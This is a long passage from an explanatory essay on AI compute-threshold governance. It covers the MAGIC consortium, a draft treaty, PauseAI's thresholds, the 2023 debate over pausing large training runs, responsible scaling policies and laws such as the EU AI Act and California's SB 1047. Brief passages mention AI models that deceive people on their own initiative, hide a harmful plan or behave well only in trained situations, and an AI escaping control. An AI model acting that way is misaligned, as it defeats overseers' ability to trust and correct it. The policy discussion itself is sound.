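In October 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis adopted the Frontier and Horizon thresholds in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, and pointed to the researcher David Dalrymple's work on how to calculate them. They also set the ban at 10^24 FLOP. Under their proposal, only a single global consortium of governments could train AI above that limit, in what they hoped would be one of the most secure facilities on Earth. They compared the consortium to CERN, the European physics laboratory whose collider no single institute could build alone.

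MAGIC's researchers would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4 and look for designs that people could understand and limit. They would move to more capable systems only after proving the existing ones safe, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Member states would share the benefits, starting with specialised scientific tools. Outside MAGIC, governments would order cloud providers to block training runs above the cap. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this would require no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs. Such tracking may be enough for rented machines, but it would not cover a company that trains in its own data centre. They accepted that a lasting ban would also require control over the supply of chips.

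They acknowledged other weaknesses. One laboratory would probably make slower progress than many competing teams, so they allowed for a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Open membership would make secrets harder to keep. Most awkwardly, a safer design might achieve the same ability with a smaller model, and if that technique leaked, others could use it to make the largest models far more capable. They did not address whether governments would agree to the proposal.

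In *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), Andrea Miotti, who worked at the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI, included the consortium in a wider programme for the AI safety summit that Britain was about to host. Under this programme, companies could not cross the upper limit, a "moratorium threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Between a lower "danger threshold" and that limit, they would have to give a regulator positive evidence that a system is safe before building it.

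Miotti contrasted this with responsible scaling policies, the voluntary rules under which companies such as Anthropic test their models and promise safeguards if the tests reveal certain dangers. He objected that under these policies a system counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, and that nobody has a complete list of dangers to test for. His examples of acceptable evidence included proof that a model can't deceive people on its own initiative and that breaking its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. He admitted that experts did not know how to provide such evidence. If regulators had applied his standard strictly, the middle tier would also have worked as a ban, at least until the science improved.

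Miotti gave several reasons for choosing 10^24 FLOP. The roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted in 1998 that computers would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. GPT-4 had scored near the top of human candidates on the bar exam. Leaders of AI companies expected human-level systems within a few years, and the vast majority of AI work needed far less than 10^24 FLOP. These are reasons for a strict limit soon, but they support 10^23 or 10^25 almost as well. Moravec's forecast was also about a computer's speed, which doesn't convert directly into the total computation used in a training run. Miotti also mixed up the two possible errors, writing that a threshold set too low could let someone build AGI outside MAGIC, when that is the risk of setting it too high.

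### The treaty, article by article

Miotti and Akash Wasil then turned the programme into legal text in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Their draft, published in November, borrowed from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons.

Article I defines AGI as AI with human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks, and superintelligence as AI that exceeds humans in most or all domains. It also defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers do most of their training in 16-bit or shorter formats, so a literal reading would exclude much of the computation in a modern run. The drafters surely did not intend this, but they included no conversion table like the one in the July proposal.

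Article II contains the main obligations. States must prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP for both civilian and military purposes. They must regulate systems starting at 10^21 FLOP, and developers must show that they follow safeguards such as security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits. The article separately bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computation they need, so the ban would still apply if better algorithms made the cap obsolete. States must report suspected violations to the UN Security Council.

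Both figures were strict. *Taking control* had described 10^24 FLOP as about the size of ChatGPT, but GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, already exceeded it, and GPT-4 did so about twentyfold. The draft bans possession and use and makes no exception for existing models, so governments would have had to withdraw a very popular product. The lower figure, 10^21 FLOP, would have covered much smaller models, including GPT-2 from 2019. A single H100 at 40 per cent utilisation passes that amount in about a month, at a cost of perhaps $1,000, so a graduate student could have needed an outside audit, even though Miotti had promised to leave most AI development alone.

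Under Article III, states meet in Geneva a year after the treaty takes effect, and at least once a year after that, to review the moratorium threshold. The article calls the thresholds imperfect proxies and acknowledges that dangerous systems will need less computation over time.

Article IV requires each state to have emergency plans and to show in regular tests that it can halt a run before or immediately after it crosses the cap, or cut off access to a dangerous model. States would have little time to react, because 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days. In *Taking control*, Miotti imagined a drill in which a government has OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes.

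Article V covers monitoring. States would report the number and location of "large concentrations" of advanced chips, but the draft doesn't specify how many chips make a concentration large. States would also accept that verification must extend to secret facilities, but they would promise only to negotiate in good faith on visits by independent investigators.

Article VI commits the parties to negotiate over an international agency, which would verify compliance, study how to control very powerful systems, and adjust both thresholds. The agency could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Until the agency exists, the annual conferences can discuss new figures, but the draft has no voting rule for adopting them. A long wait for consensus would be a problem because the cap must keep falling.

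Under Articles VII to IX, states work towards sharing the benefits of safe AI, set up a hotline between their leaders, protect whistleblowers, and negotiate to prevent an arms race. Article X repeats the duty to meet every year. Article XI lets countries impose stricter rules, including rules based on test scores or dangerous abilities. Article XII calls for disputes to be settled peacefully, whereas Yudkowsky had proposed allowing airstrikes. The draft contains no penalties, although *Taking control* suggested sanctions and a ban on chip exports to countries that stayed out.

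Under Article XIII, the treaty enters into force 60 days after the second ratification, so two countries with no leading AI companies could have brought it into force. Any state may leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea used a similar clause in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice.

In Miotti's timetable, one major country would adopt a national cap first, and most of the big AI powers would sign within twelve months of the British summit. Neither happened. The US executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP but did not ban any runs.

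### Should anyone be exempt?

The articles do not mention MAGIC, which pleased one reader on LessWrong. The reader argued that a cap is needed because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and an AI that escapes control is equally dangerous whether a company, an army or an international body built it. If a threshold is low enough that crossing it is certainly harmless, countries will want to cross it for their own important projects, and if there is any doubt, MAGIC should not cross it either. The reader added that people can accept a threshold being too dangerous for anyone to cross, but will not accept this if somebody else is allowed to cross it.

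The argument is strong, but it treats ignorance as the only problem with AI development. Miotti and his co-authors were equally worried about competition. Competing companies have reasons to take large steps and ignore warning signs, while a laboratory without rivals can take small steps and stop. If the danger rises gradually above 10^24 FLOP, one patient team slightly above that threshold poses a much smaller risk than a dozen hurried teams far above it.

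Miotti's own criticism of the companies makes the exemption harder to defend. He argued that there are no reliable tests for dangerous abilities and that nobody knows how to demonstrate safety. MAGIC's researchers would have been under less pressure, but they would have had to decide whether to take the next step using the same inadequate tests. Their planned starting point, a model like GPT-4, was already far over the cap.

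The treaty leaves open whether the future agency may train highly powerful systems. Article II has no exception, but Article VI gives the agency the job of researching such systems.

A rival draft from the same year, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), limited even the exempt laboratory. Its lead author was Tolga Bilge, a British forecaster and mathematics student. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could have developed models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could have developed models above 2.5 × 10^25. The upper limit is slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4, so the laboratory could have studied systems of the kind that already existed but not much larger ones. This meets most of the LessWrong reader's objection, but companies could no longer have trained a model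 with as much compute as GPT-3.

### The aitreaty.org letter

Bilge also organised an open letter at aitreaty.org, which his group released on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. The press release, PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), lists the main demands as worldwide limits on the computation used to train any one model, a "CERN for AI safety", and a commission to monitor compliance. The letter also called for a procedure to lower the limits as algorithms improved, and for shared access to safe models to give countries less reason to race to build their own.

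Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, who had also signed the pause letter, signed this one. So did Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher who had briefed the UN Security Council, and Luke Muehlhauser, a member of Anthropic's board. The letter named no figure, which probably made it easier to sign. Its use of the word "threshold" was loose enough that a reader on LessWrong asked whether it meant a maximum. In an accompanying comment, Bengio said that companies designing systems "beyond some level of computational capability should be demonstrably safe". That describes an approval requirement, whereas a limit on the computation that anyone may use sounds like a cap, so the signatories may not all have had the same treaty in mind.

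### PauseAI and its combined threshold

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to the Longterm Wiki, and it grew into a network of volunteers in several countries who protest and lobby for a halt. PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty that creates an international AI safety agency.

The agency would approve new training runs above a certain size, for which PauseAI (2024) suggests a billion parameters. This is lower than any other figure from the period. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and a billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens takes only about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Above a much higher line, developers could train general systems only if they could guarantee safety. PauseAI describes these as systems more powerful than GPT-4, and a model falls in this group if it meets any one of three conditions:

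- it has more than 10^12 parameters;
- its training used more than 10^25 FLOP;
- its developers can expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

The rule does not cover specialised systems, such as image recognition for cancer diagnosis. PauseAI explained in *Mitigating pause failures* that it added the capability condition because better data, algorithms and ways of running a model can make a small system dangerous. It conceded that this condition is hard to enforce before training.

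The parameter condition occasionally matters on its own. A model built like DeepSeek-V3 but 50% larger would have just over 10^12 parameters, and training it on the same data would take about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half of PauseAI's compute limit. Such a model probably does not deserve stricter treatment than a smaller one trained with twice the compute. The specialists whom Scholefield and colleagues reviewed preferred to drop parameters from the definition, because the parameter count largely follows training compute and is harder to monitor.

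The compute condition doesn't quite match its label either. GPT-4's own training run was about twice as large as the condition allows, so PauseAI's definition of models more powerful than GPT-4 includes GPT-4 itself.

What appears to be an older version of the definition set the capability condition at an expected score above 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and professional subjects. That was GPT-4's score, so the later wording kept the same level but compared models with GPT-4 directly. A fixed score is easier to check, but developers can train for it, and a model can be dangerous in ways that a general-knowledge test doesn't measure. The wording of October 2024 was still on PauseAI's website in May 2026, with the threshold of 10^25 FLOP unchanged. By then the comparison with GPT-4 was the stricter condition, and it would have ruled out new versions of most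 of the models that people used every day.

PauseAI expects the compute limit to fail eventually, when someone could train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. It therefore wants governments to consider restricting the publication of more efficient training methods, and even restricting progress in chip design. PauseAI acknowledges that limits on publishing algorithms would be much harder to enforce than limits on compute, because hardware is easier to trace than software. Few other proposals of 2023 went as far. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute published a plan for compute caps that November, and Miotti and Bilge worked together on *A Narrow Path* the following year, but both plans relied mainly on limiting computation.

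## Autumn 2023: would a pause on large runs reduce the danger?

The treaty drafts of 2023 were based on the assumption that stopping the largest training runs would make the world safer. Some people who also worried about AI catastrophe doubted this, and the two sides debated it in September 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site. David Manheim and Holly Elmore argued for a pause. Nora Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, argued against one, and Matthew Barnett, of Epoch AI, argued against an indefinite pause.

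Nobody in the debate defended the six-month pause that the open letter had asked for. Scott Alexander, who summarized the debate, noted that most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway. Elmore wanted a worldwide halt to frontier models until it was safe to continue. Manheim wanted an agreement among countries and international corporations. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, endorsed that proposal and Manheim's warning that "we absolutely cannot delay responding".

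### Safety research without new models

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) made the fullest case against a pause. Much of it concerns alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want. Belrose argued that researchers make progress on alignment by testing methods on real systems and correcting what goes wrong. She expected that a pause would limit them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align pretty well, so progress would stall and plausible but false theories would become accepted. She thought this had happened before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when the field had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and, in her view, its theoretical work achieved very little.

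The weak point in Belrose's argument is her claim that researchers had little left to learn from GPT-4. She based it on the fact that developers can read and change every number inside a neural network. Training adjusts all of those numbers to improve performance, so she expected it to remove a secret plan to harm people, since such a plan does not improve the model's score. One commenter replied that researchers could not reliably distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in situations like those it was trained on. If that is right, safety researchers still had plenty to do with GPT-4. The years before 2020 are also a poor comparison, because researchers would have had GPT-4 to study during a pause. Her argument is stronger against a long pause, since methods that work on one generation of models may fail on a much more capable one.

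In March 2026 Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, returned to the question in an essay on restraint. He wants to use the time gained by a pause mainly for alignment research by AI systems, because human researchers are scarce and slow. A law that left researchers without capable models, or without the computing power to run them, would defeat that purpose. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares would rather use the time to make humans intelligent enough to solve the problem. Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade, and doubts a pause could last that long.

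### The jump when a pause ends

The most common objection was compute overhang. If a law stops large training runs while chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful, developers can suddenly train much larger models when the law lapses. Belrose thought sudden jumps of this kind accounted for nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, because people would have little time to notice and correct a fault. She concluded that a pause could add more danger when it ended than it had removed while it lasted.

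The size of the jump depends on what companies do in the meantime. Imagine that governments cap training runs at 10^25 FLOP, at a time when the largest runs are exactly that size, and lift the cap after three years. Three rates matter:

- Computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, the figure Belrose used, which makes a factor of 2^(3/2.5), or about 2.3.
- Better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every eight months, an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that Carlsmith cites. Over three years that makes 2^(36/8), or about 23.
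- Without a cap, the largest runs would have grown fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates they have since 2020, which makes 5^3, or 125.

If companies spend the same amount on a training run after the cap ends as they did before it, they can afford a run 2.3 times as large. If they have kept buying chips as though the cap did not exist, they can start one 125 times as large. They might well keep buying, because a training cap still lets them run finished models for customers, and many of the same chips can be used for both training and running models. By the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, a 125-fold increase lowers a model's loss by about 21 per cent in one step, compared with 8 per cent for a normal year's growth. The run would still take about 100 days on about 360,000 H100s, so the public would have a few months' notice.

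Better methods do not add to this jump, because developers can use them under a fixed cap as soon as they appear. By the third year, a run of 10^25 FLOP achieves what would have taken 2.3 × 10^26 at the start, so the pause has held back much less than its name suggests. A ceiling that falls to cancel out better methods, as Yudkowsky proposed, does hold ability constant, but it stores up a far larger jump:

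| Limit during the three years | Largest legal run at the end | Jump if spending stays flat | Jump if chip buying continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs capped at 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 2.3 times | 125 times |
| Cap falls as methods improve | 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 52 times | 2,800 times |
| Runs capped at 10^25 FLOP, chip stocks frozen | 10^25 FLOP | none | not possible |

Freezing each company's stock of chips removes most of the problem. A company could still pool its chips with a rival's or extend its training run from 100 days to nine months, which would let it use 2.7 times as much computing. Governments would have to define the freeze in H100 equivalents, as with any other limit on chips.

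Governments could also lift the cap gradually. If companies keep buying chips during the pause, they could afford runs five times as large each year. A legal limit that also rises fivefold a year would never catch up with what they can afford, so the pause would become a lasting three-year delay with no jump. A limit that rises tenfold a year would catch up after seven years, and one that rises 25-fold a year would catch up after three. Belrose objected that even a gradual lifting makes legal computing power grow faster than it would have without the pause, which is true of the tenfold and 25-fold schedules but not of the fivefold one. She also doubted that politicians would stick to a careful schedule once other countries began to catch up. Elmore said that overhang could conceivably make a pause too dangerous, but she thought scheduled increases or tighter control of chip production could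 deal with it.

All of this assumes that a technology catches up after being held back. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, December 2023), Jeffrey Heninger examined several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example of this. The closest was the land speed record, which did not change for most of the period from 1939 to 1963 while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Someone then put a jet engine in a car, and the record rose rapidly for two years but did not quite return to its old trend. Readers of the LessWrong version, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, also discussed navies between the world wars, and the reply was that something similar might have happened to the American navy but not to those of the other great powers.

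AI Impacts offered some reasons for the lack of examples. Temporary bans tend to become permanent or give way to stricter rules than before. Investors and talented people leave a field that governments have shut down, and the people are slower to return than the money. Progress in the key component may also slow when its main market disappears, and AI is one of the main markets for advanced chips. The evidence is weaker than the number of graphs suggests, because very few technologies have gone through a pause imposed from outside. Heninger also could not find comparable cost data for alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933. The evidence still makes a full 125-fold jump look like the bad case rather than the expected one.

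### Countries and companies that keep going

A pause might also put people who care less about safety in the lead. Belrose reasoned that the pause governments were likely to adopt would cover only some Western countries. Belrose also expected other countries to keep building more capable systems and to compete for researchers who wanted to leave. Secret laboratories in the West could rent computing power abroad. The least cautious people would then do more of the work, which would raise the risk.

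Pause advocates answered that they were asking for a worldwide agreement. In *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* (June 2025), Elmore still complained that people cited the researcher Carl Shulman against her cause. By her account, he had objected only to unilateral pauses, which PauseAI does not advocate. This answers the objection to the policy, but a campaign for a global treaty may still end in a national law. Two people sympathetic to restraint were unsure whether a pause limited to some countries would help. Holden Karnofsky, in *We’re Not Ready* (2023), found it much harder to say whether a partial pause would be good, and worried that a badly designed one would drive out the careful developers while the rest raced ahead. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought that a Western pause on training alone would have ambiguous effects.

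Belrose thought a worldwide agreement hopeless, because each country would gain so much by staying out or cheating. This treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that it may be closer to a stag hunt. In that game, hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone, so a hunter who trusts the others does better by joining them.

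He illustrates this with two countries. If yours alone rushes to build superintelligence, the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent, and otherwise you lead the world. If your rival builds it first, the chance is 60 per cent, and otherwise the rival leads. If both go slowly, the chance falls to 10 per cent and the outcome is somewhere between the two. Let a world you lead be worth 1, a world the rival leads be worth v, and extinction be worth nothing. Taking the midpoint for the slow outcome:

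both go slowly: 0.9 × (1 + v) / 2

you alone rush: 0.5 × 1

If your rival is keeping to a pause, going slowly is better for you whenever v is above 1/9, meaning you think a world under your rival's leadership would be more than a ninth as good as one under yours. But if the rival is rushing, rushing is better for you too, so the outcome can depend on what each side expects the other to do.

Carlsmith uses these probabilities as an illustration, not as estimates. He adds that a government that does not believe in the danger will rush regardless and will not find any agreement attractive. He also criticises safety advocates for being unwilling to admit that democracies could lose their lead over authoritarian states because of a pause, and that those states might then use AI to gain permanent dominance.

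Even a good agreement is effective only for a limited time if someone outside it keeps developing AI. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need a little over two years to match a leader who has stopped. A developer with a hundredth would need about four and a half. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers need computing power for their experiments, but he notes that AI systems that do research could speed up progress.

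### What a long ban would require

Barnett started from the falling cost of training. He cited an estimate that human-level AI might eventually take only about 10^24 FLOP, which already cost around $1 million. He thought that even if an international ban on chip production raised the price of computing about tenfold, ordinary progress in hardware could cancel the effect within perhaps a decade. To keep a ban going for longer than a few decades, governments would have to monitor ever more people and police research on algorithms, most of which consists of ideas anyone can write down. He concluded that this would probably take a global police state. Belrose agreed, and considered permanent global tyranny an existential catastrophe in itself.

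Barnett thought a pause could become permanent even if advocates asked only for a short one. Germany stopped some of its nuclear reactors for three months in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, and the measure became part of a permanent exit from nuclear power. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. An indefinite ban is hard to reconcile with the overhang objection, because the jump would come only after the ban was lifted. Barnett connected the two by suggesting that fear of the jump would make governments reluctant to lift the ban.

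Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts replied that people and states would almost certainly drop a pause rather than accept totalitarian rule to preserve it. Another participant thought it would be much easier to ban progress in chips and algorithms than to build a police state. Both replies are somewhat persuasive, but a ban on algorithmic research needs a way to catch people who do it in secret. Being highly confident of catching them would require surveillance that Carlsmith finds extremely scary, and much worse than what it takes to monitor large stocks of chips. He would settle for a shorter delay. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling computing power alone, with limits that tighten as methods improve. He also considers those years the most valuable for safety research.

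Carlsmith worries more about who would control AI during the pause. A national regulator can approve or refuse a company's plans without owning any AI, much as the US aviation authority certifies aircraft without building them. Rival powers have no such neutral body between them, which creates pressure to merge all advanced work into one project, like the MAGIC consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed that same autumn. Carlsmith counts the resulting concentration of power among his main reservations about international restraint.

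### The cost of waiting

Barnett also counted what people would lose if safe, highly capable AI arrived later, including great wealth and cures for ageing and disease. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* did much to spread fear of AI, made this case in 2026 from the point of view of people alive today. Some of them die every year, and safe superintelligence might have saved them. According to Carlsmith, Bostrom concludes that these people should want a delay of a few years at most.

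In its simplest form, the calculation assumes that safe superintelligence would end all other causes of death. Let p be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if developers build it now, and m the share of people who would otherwise die in a year. Another year of waiting is worth it if it lowers p by more than

m × (1 − p)

With p at 20 per cent and Bostrom's figure of 2.5 per cent for m, a year of delay must cut the risk by 2 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks 2.5 per cent is too high and uses 0.75 per cent, roughly the share of the world's population that dies each year, which lowers the required cut to 0.6 points. When he considers the survival of civilisation, he replaces m with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of another catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and the required cut falls below 0.1 points. He expects safety research to achieve such reductions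 easily for years, though maybe not for decades.

The answer depends heavily on whether future generations count. Two decades earlier, in a calculation that counted them, Bostrom found that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Many advocates of a ban would dislike Carlsmith's conclusion, even though he also gives future people a great deal of weight. He argues that a rule forbidding advanced AI until someone proves it safe, or until almost everyone agrees that it is, could keep a pause going long after it had stopped being worth the other risks.

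### Stopping when tests find danger

Many participants who rejected a fixed limit still wanted companies to stop at some point. The best-known alternative that autumn was the responsible scaling policy, which Miotti attacked in *Taking control*. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, set out the idea that September in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A company that adopts such a policy states which abilities its present safeguards can handle, how it will test for abilities they can't handle, and what it will do if it finds any. It also promises to pause if it can't improve the safeguards quickly, and lets outsiders check that it keeps its word.

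A company whose tests show that a model could help someone build a biological weapon may release the model only if users cannot get that help from it. If its security is too weak to stop thieves from copying the model, the company must protect the model as well as it can and train no more models with that ability until security improves. METR hoped this would appeal both to people who thought AI extremely dangerous and to people who thought it too early to worry, since development would stop only if the danger turned out to be real.

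Unlike a cap, a responsible scaling policy lets a company train a model of any size and requires the company to stop only if the tests go badly. One contributor to the forum debate, who called this a conditional pause, expected it to win far more support and to leave safety researchers with better models to study. The contributor conceded that a fixed limit is simpler to explain and harder to game.

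METR credited Christiano with much of the thinking behind responsible scaling policies, which he defended with reservations. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) wrote that in an ideal world the safest action would be to pause at once. He thought an effective worldwide pause that included the production of some computing hardware would reduce the risk further than company policies could. But he considered such a pause politically and practically difficult, with major downsides, and did not want it to be the only option. He thought a very good, well-implemented policy might cut the risk perhaps tenfold, because clear signs of dangerous abilities would probably appear before a catastrophe. He also thought existing risk was low enough that developers with a good plan for detecting danger could defensibly continue.

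Christiano thought voluntary policies were not enough and wanted governments to regulate. He suggested that they might limit how fast the computation behind frontier models grows, adjusted for improvements in methods. He also accepted that a tenfold reduction in risk could still leave a 1 per cent chance of private companies causing human extinction, and that people could reasonably say this was not responsible.

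One advocate of a fixed limit, commenting on Christiano's post, objected that Anthropic's policy let the company continue as long as its own staff and trustees did not judge the risk too high. The critic also expected such policies to create a perception of safety and distract from legislation. Christiano thought they would make laws easier to pass, because regulators could copy and strengthen what companies already did. Another objection on the forum was that stopping the leading companies requires laws, treaties and public support, which take years to secure, and a test result would not give years of warning. A company that plans to stop just before its models become too dangerous must also be able to tell when it is near that point.

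METR's own text contains an exception that supports the critics. A company may in some cases keep scaling up its models if it believes that other developers are creating unacceptable risks and it has tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It must tell its board and the authorities openly that continuing is no longer safe. METR included the exception so that careful companies would not fall behind careless ones, but it makes the promise to stop weakest in a race, when the promise matters most. In October, after readers complained, METR edited the document to make clear that it did not regard these policies as a substitute for regulation.

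Carlsmith prefers a design that combines the two camps' approaches. Governments would enforce restraint and control computing power, but the rules would work like a responsible scaling policy, with a new decision at each level of capability instead of one long pause. Within a country, a company would submit its evidence of safety to a neutral regulator, which would keep the company's secrets. He sees no easy equivalent between the United States and China. An international inspector would need to see the methods behind a new model to judge whether it was safe, and each government would assume that its rival was reading whatever it submitted.

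## 2023 to 2025: governments adopt thresholds, mostly for disclosure

On 30 October 2023, the day Bilge's group released its letter calling for an AI treaty, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. According to Pistillo and colleagues, this was the first compute threshold in actual use.

Over the next two years, American legislators put the same figure into many bills, and the European Union chose one a tenth as high. The measures that became law require developers to assess and disclose risks. Proposals that would have let officials block a model's release or training did not pass.

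| Measure | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 FLOP | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| Center for AI Policy's model bill (2024) | 10^24 FLOP to register; dangerous or leading abilities for permits | Permits for hardware, training, possession and release | Proposal only |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Law |
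| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Safety protocol before training, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Vetoed September 2024 |
| US Senate bill S.5616 (2024) | 10^26 FLOP | Evaluation before release, which officials could prohibit | Lapsed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 FLOP; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports | Law |
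| New York RAISE Act (2025) | As SB 53, after amendment | Much the same as SB 53 | Law |
| US Senate bill S.2938 (2025) | 10^26 FLOP | Compulsory government testing programme | In committee, June 2026 |

### Thresholds in Washington and Brussels

The executive order's threshold was about five times the computing power used to train GPT-4, so no model at the time reached it. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a month before Grok 3 became the first model to pass the threshold.

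The European Parliament and Council adopted the AI Act in June 2024. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) explained, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The European Commission can also put a model trained with less compute in this category, so staying below the threshold does not guarantee that a developer avoids these duties.

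A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers many more models than one of 10^26. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the American think tank CSIS, counted three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 and about fifteen more above 10^25. The European law is the stricter one, but CSIS reports that negotiators for the EU's national governments were at first unwilling to put any duties on developers of frontier models.

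### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with the executive order's threshold of 10^26. To account for better algorithms, the bill initially also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one above the threshold, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*.

Legislators later replaced that clause with a cost test. A new model now counted only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Since a model had to meet both conditions, the real threshold was whichever was higher:

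threshold = max(10^26 FLOP, $100 million / price per FLOP)

At MIRI's rough figure of $1 million for 10^24 FLOP, 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, so the two tests coincide. If the price of computing then halves every 2.5 years, $100 million buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP after five years, and the threshold rises to that amount. Yudkowsky had wanted a limit that falls as methods improve. From 2027 a state agency could have lowered the number of operations, but only the legislature could have lowered the dollar figure. Once computing became cheap enough, lowering the number of operations would no longer have tightened the threshold.

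The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required developers to do three things before training began: protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and publish a protocol for testing whether it could cause "critical harm". Such harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. After training, developers had to run the tests. If the tests showed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, developers could not release the model or use it for anything except further training and evaluation.

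SB 1047 prohibited some uses of a finished model, but a company could begin a training run of any size without anyone's permission. The state's attorney general could sue afterwards. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the training computation, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

The bill came closest to licensing in June. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an official analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, proposed that from 2028 developers should need a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a model. By August, an annual audit had replaced the certificate.

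Companies that rent out computing power also had to check a customer's identity and purpose if the customer used enough of it to train a covered model. But the rule applied only to clusters with a peak speed of at least 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s. A customer could have trained a covered model in 100 days on less than a third of that.

### The dispute over open models and start-ups

SB 1047 passed the state senate by 32 votes to 1. Its official sponsors were three advocacy groups, including Encode Justice, which had asked Congress for federal licensing the previous autumn. Trade associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it.

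One of the Chamber's objections was to an exemption in an early version of the bill. To qualify, developers had to certify before training a model that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The Chamber called this a "perpetual catch-22" because developers cannot test a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly committee agreed that the rule put developers in an impossible position and removed the exemption, so every developer above the threshold had the same duties, whatever capabilities it expected its model to have.

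Another objection concerned open models, whose parameters anyone can download, because a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's machines. The Chamber argued that the shutdown rule, and liability for what strangers did with a model, would discourage companies from publishing models. It wanted the law to hold the malicious user responsible. The committee narrowed the shutdown rule to models that the developer controls.

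Fortune (2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher whose start-up World Labs had raised $230 million, wrote that the bill would harm American innovation. Supporters replied that the thresholds exempted small companies. The blogger Zvi stressed in *Guide to SB 1047* that the bill applied only to those who spent $100 million training a model, spent $10 million adapting one that had cost that much, or rented out a very large cluster. Wiener also presented the bill as help for start-ups, because it included plans for a public computing cluster they could use.

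The supporters were right about direct duties, but many start-ups build on large models that other companies publish. Under SB 1047, the original developer stayed responsible for versions that others had adapted with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of so many versions. It cited leaked figures that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's statement that further training on 50 to 100 examples starts to change a model's behaviour. Those examples come to roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of the original data. A company such as Meta might have stopped publishing its largest models, and start-ups far below any threshold would then have lost access to them.

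It's hard to say how likely that was. The final bill required reasonable care rather than a guarantee. It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, and harm that the model had not materially contributed to.

### The veto and what replaced it

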